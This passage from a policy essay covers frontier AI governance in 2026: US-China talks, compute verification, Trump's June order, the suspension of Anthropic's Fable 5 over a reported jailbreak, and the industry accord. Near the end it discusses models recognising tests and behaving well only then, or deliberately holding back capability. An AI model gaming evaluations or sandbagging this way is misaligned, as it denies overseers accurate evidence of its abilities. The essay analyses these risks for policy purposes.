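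The rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China. They do not slow training or internal use, or stop developers from publishing a model's weights. They are therefore good evidence that China will delay a release when it cares about the risk, but not that it would slow down its development of AI. DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors came within months of the frontier while these rules were in force, which makes it harder to argue that any check before release would cripple an industry.

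China may be about to go further. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. "Whole life cycle" could include training and internal use, but the announcement listed no requirements for developers. The government has also changed its mind before. It planned to submit a draft AI law to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped it from its 2025 plan.

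### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years passed without another round. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing to resume the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

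Xi visited Washington that September, and the two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before the summit, officials had discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but the published sentences don't define an incident or require either side to report one.

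CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's text, however, uses "AI" throughout. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

Xi urged safeguards at that summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). This counts against the assumption that only the United States would ever hold back. But a country that is behind has an interest in asking the leading country to slow down, so Xi's appeal does not show what limits China would accept for itself.

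The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

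No written statement released after the talks confirms what Bessent said. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention guardrails or military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. An earlier, narrower promise was confirmed in writing in November 2024, when the White House stated that President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

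The two countries have a way to talk about accidents, but for now they have no common rule. None of the published terms limits training, requires a test before release or allows inspections.

The United States also tightened its limits on exports of AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected this to test relations. Access to chips is probably the closest thing in AI to the trade that non-members of the Montreal Protocol stood to lose. But a country could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining, whereas China can't get American chips by adopting a safety rule. If adopting one did give it access, China would have a stronger reason to accept inspections. Amodei and others who want to deny China advanced chips would reply that the chips would help it catch up, and that it might keep using them after breaking the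 agreement.

### What inspectors would have to check

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can accept limits that outsiders can verify and audit. How hard this would be depends on what the rule covers.

A rule about release is the easiest to check. Foreign testers can download published weights or open an account with a public service, then see whether the model does what the rule forbids. Testing a limited release is harder because the testers first have to get access.

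Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. Suppose a rule covers any run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. A run of that size would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 90 days on 32,000 chips. With cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellites can find large data centres, and electricity companies know how much power each one uses.

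A cheat could spread the same run over a year and need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which is much easier to conceal in an ordinary data centre. Better methods also make the limit less useful over time. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance would take an eighth of the chips after two years, and copying another model's answers could reduce the number further.

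Inspectors could also count the chips, since only a few factories can make the best ones, but the records are incomplete. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year. The difference between those figures is enough chips for several of the 32,000-chip runs.

Even with an exact count of the chips, inspectors would not know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would later rerun small parts of the training from the developer's records and check the results against the fingerprints. This could reveal a forbidden training run without giving inspectors the whole model. But both countries would have to trust the chips, and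 in July 2025 the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling it.

| What the rule limits | What outsiders can check now | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Release | How published models and public services behave | Access to limited releases |
| Chips | Factories, exports, large data centres | A reliable count of chips already sold or smuggled |
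| Training runs | Large sites and their electricity use | Records of what the chips computed |
| Internal use | Mostly what developers disclose | Inspectors or monitoring inside the company |

Internal use is the hardest to check, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it and looks much like any other work in a data centre. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help to monitor agreements. That would help only if both governments trusted the system.

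### Would cheating pay?

Sceptics of a common rule point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. They expect the temptation to be greater with AI. Suppose getting away with cheating is worth *g*, getting caught costs *L*, and *p* is the chance that the others find out in time to respond. Cheating then pays when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *L*.

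If a secret lead is worth 100 and the penalty is 20, inspectors need a better than 83 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time for the agreement to deter cheating. If the lead is worth only 10, a chance of just over 33 per cent is enough. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest against agreements to give up a decisive advantage, which would also reduce the danger most. The large benefits of a common rule in formal models also depend on everyone obeying it.

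People have cheated on the ozone treaty too. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas whose production should have ended by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply. Scientists could discover the problem without factory inspections because the gas had drifted to the monitoring stations.

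That took about six years, a delay the ozone layer could survive. A country that secretly broke a limit on training AI models might within months have the model and be using it to build the next one. Losing trade afterwards would not take that lead away. A government that fears this will want inspectors in the other country's data centres before it slows its own developers, and it will have to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres in return.

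A rule about release requires much less trust. A developer might lie about its tests, but to gain customers and influence from a public release, it has to let outsiders use the model, and some of them can repeat the tests.

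## Approval before release for frontier AI in 2026

The United States moved some way towards pre-release approval in 2026 but did not pass a law requiring it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their strongest models before giving them to anyone else. Ten days later his administration made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models it had just released. Throughout, Trump justified his policy as necessary to stay ahead of the world in AI.

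### The order of 2 June

In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". He gives several agencies 60 days to set up a review. They must build a classified benchmark of how well a model can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

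The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together. The order doesn't set the length of time between this limited release and public release.

Participation is voluntary, because the order bars using the framework to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short. The definition does look narrow, since it depends on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent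 at designing pathogens would apparently fall outside it.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but creates the government benchmark such an agency would need to judge when a model has become dangerous. The benchmark is half of what an approval authority needs. It determines which models officials look at, but the order doesn't specify what a developer must show about a covered model before releasing it.

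### Two companies in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received a letter from the US government forbidding any foreign national from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The legal basis was export controls, the rules on transferring sensitive technology to foreigners. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

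The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learnt of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it found that other public models could spot them without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

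Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, and outsiders have seen too little of the government's evidence to judge who was right. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls. The German broadcaster DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did so after Anthropic accepted conditions, including looking for security risks and dealing with them proactively.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

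### Is this a licence?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. He makes this case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and in an October article for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but he argues that a company that has watched the government take a competitor's best product off the market will treat the next request as an order. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

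*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a report that originated with CNBC, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to decide which companies could use new models early. Developers had previously made that decision. In the same report, an official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

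Just Security raised a legal objection, arguing that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without authority from Congress and that the courts would quickly stop it from trying. That may be right about a general permit system. But the administration used an existing power against Anthropic, which complied the same day, and a court can help only a company willing to sue the government while its product is off the market.

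Conner seems right about the effect, but there was no rule in June. Under an approval system such as the one for medicines, a company knows what evidence it must submit, and the authority has to judge that evidence. The administration finished its framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had seen it and whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. A month earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked Trump to publish it.

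Secret approval standards make favouritism easy. Conner imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, fears that officials who stand between a developer and its revenue could ask for concessions, and that demands about safety may later become demands about speech. During the race for a Covid-19 vaccine, the FDA's published standards made such abuses harder because outsiders could check whether officials were following them.

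Conner proposes a law that would let the government restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. While complying, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

*From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by RANE, a firm that advises companies on political risk, raised the objection that someone else will build the technology. It warned that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. The point about sales is a good one, because a foreign company that lost Fable overnight has a reason to prefer a Chinese model it can download and keep. The point about development is usually weaker for a check at release. But the June letter was unusual because it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. A test of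 the finished product would not have needed that restriction, which probably slowed the company's research a little.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed an accord at the White House on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length. Under the accord, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

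The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Each company chooses its own auditor, the auditor cannot stop a release, and the reported terms don't oblige anyone to publish the findings. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

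The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, because it starts during training and so covers unreleased models. But it sets no limit on speed, and Gan's model suggests that companies would respond to a duty to do more safety work partly by racing faster.

### The Senate draft and the state laws

Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create something closer to a licence. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarises what Reuters learnt about it from aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic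 Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

A power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval, because a model can be released if officials do nothing, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. To block a model, officials would have to notice the danger and build a case in time, probably with less information than the developer has. It therefore matters who runs the tests, which the negotiators had not settled. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

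A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for more in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It called for binding government standards, and for compulsory independent audits before a company deploys a model internally or externally. It also asked Congress to leave states free to go further. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September the talks had stalled, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

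The state laws that the bill would override rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill that forbade releasing a model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause, and the final law resembles California's. Both laws resemble the rules for reporting a medicine's side effects, but neither requires the approval that a medicine needs before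 it is sold.

| Measure | Who decides on release | On what evidence | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The developer, after an optional review | Classified hacking tests | Nothing under the order itself |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Commerce Department | Mostly undisclosed | Penalties under export law |
| White House accord | The developer | Its own checks and an auditor's | No legal penalty |
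| Senate draft | The developer, unless the government blocks it | Not settled | A block, open to challenge in court |
| California | The developer | Its own published framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer | Its own published framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The only measure in force that stopped a release outright was also the one with the least public evidence behind it.

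### The call to slow down, and who would gain

In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for the industry to slow down, but none of these measures includes a slowdown. Approval before release governs what happens to a finished model, not how quickly companies build the next one. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the accord that followed left it out.

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because they would keep competitors out. Andreessen made this charge in 2023. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry comes to control its regulator.

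The suspicion has a sound economic basis when a rule costs every developer about the same. If preparing a model for review costs $20 million, that adds 1 per cent to the cost of a $2 billion model and 40 per cent to the cost of a $50 million one. Legislators can exempt small developers, as California does, but a growing company will eventually lose the exemption. The worry is at least as strong where incumbents write the standards. Under the accord, the six companies will meet regularly to agree on best practice, and newcomers have no place in those meetings.

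By contrast, a limit on pace that applies only to the most capable models would let everyone else catch up, so it would not help the leaders keep their position. It could still benefit them financially, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly can save a great deal on computing without fear of losing customers to one another. Competition authorities normally treat such agreements as cartels. A government could remove most of that concern by setting the pace itself and publishing its reasons.

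Anthropic still supported a statutory power to block releases on the day it lost the use of its own best models, which is slight evidence against the cynical reading of its motives. But a company can believe a danger is real and also profit from the remedy. Asking whom a proposed rule binds and who writes it is more useful than guessing at motives.

### Can regulators test a model like a drug?

The 2024 proposal *Certified Safe* remains a useful sketch of what full approval would involve. Only the largest AI projects would need approval, once before training and again before release, and the regulator would keep monitoring them afterward. The proposal lists five difficulties: preventing developers from deploying without permission, deciding what makes a model ready, getting reliable results from experiments, sparing harmless models the process, and keeping the burden down. The dispute over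 Fable was largely about what makes a model ready. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak makes a model unfit for release, and they had no written standard to settle the question.

AI models are harder to regulate than drugs, partly because a pill doesn't change after its trial. A developer may adjust a model every few weeks, and customers connect it to tools and other software that can make it far more capable than it was in the laboratory. Aviation rules offer a partial answer. The FAA requires new approval for major changes to an airliner and has simpler procedures for minor ones. An AI regulator would have to classify changes by how they affect what the model can do, because a small change to the software can have a large effect on its abilities.

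Testing before release can also miss rare failures. Suppose one attempt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who make 100,000 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. If the public then sends the model 200 million requests a day, and these succeed at the same rate, about 20 a day will get past the safeguards. Real attackers do better than chance, since they can copy whatever works. Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually, so a regulator would have to judge both the model and the developer's ability to monitor it and respond to failures.

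The hardest difficulty is that an AI model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, a problem with no counterpart in medicine. Joe Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model sometimes behaved worse. If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, a larger test produces more misleading evidence, whereas a larger drug trial reduces the chance that luck explains the result.

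A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some questions more than others. If a model writes a working attack on a bank's software, a regulator can be fairly confident that it has that ability, since success is hard to fake. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may be holding back. Test-awareness most undermines tests of whether the model would attack the bank unprompted. Reviewers could make their tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings, or watch it closely during a limited release, but none of these gives as much confidence as a good phase 3 trial.

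AI releases also differ in how far they can be recalled. Anthropic could switch Fable off almost at once, though it could not withdraw answers that others had already saved. Nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded. The comparison with drugs is a poor guide to how much a test can prove, but it supports being strictest about releases that nobody can reverse.

### What a review costs in lead time

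Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety rules would affect America's AI race with China much less than chips and spending do. He estimates that the rules would reduce America's tenfold advantage in computing power by at most about 2 per cent. Selling China enough chips to raise its total computing power by a tenth would reduce the advantage to about 9.1 times, a loss more than four times as large.

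Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a developer makes up for a 2 per cent loss of computing power in about a week.

Approval takes time as well as money. How much the delay reduces a developer's lead depends on what stops during the review. Suppose a review holds up release for 30 days while research continues, and a tenth of the developer's progress depends on income and feedback from released models. The developer then falls about three days behind where it would have been. Reviewing every model this way does not add three more days each time, because the income arrives a month late but then continues.

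Requiring review before training, rather than before release, could reduce how many models a developer trains. Suppose a developer trains a new model every four months, but has to wait 30 days for permission each time and can do nothing useful while it waits. In two years it would get through 4.8 rounds of training instead of six.

| Requirement | Development time lost |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent more spending on training | About a week in all |
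| 30-day review before release | About 3 days in all |
| 30-day review before each training run | Almost 5 months after two years |

CAISI measured a lead of roughly eight months over the best Chinese open model. A lead of that size would easily survive the first two delays, but the third would cut it to about three months if the rival kept its pace. These numbers are rough, and a sensible developer would find other work for its staff and chips during the wait.

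Two replies to Alexander are stronger than the bare fact of delay. The first is that reviews tend to get longer. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA acted, and the FDA could extend that wait to 180 days at most. Congress ended this automatic clearance in 1962. A 30-day review of AI models could become a 90-day one, particularly if a small office has to examine many models with a test that nobody trusts. The second is that AI research has sped up, so each month of waiting delays more progress than it used to.

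Uncertainty may do more harm than the length of the wait. A developer that knows it will face a 30-day review can start preparing a month earlier and lose very little, but it can't plan for a letter that arrives at 5:21 on a Friday. OpenAI's 12-day wait was short compared with any published estimate of the American lead, but when it began, neither the company nor its customers knew how long it would last. OpenAI said at the time that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. With a published standard and a deadline, the company would have lost less and the public would have learned more about whether the model was safe.
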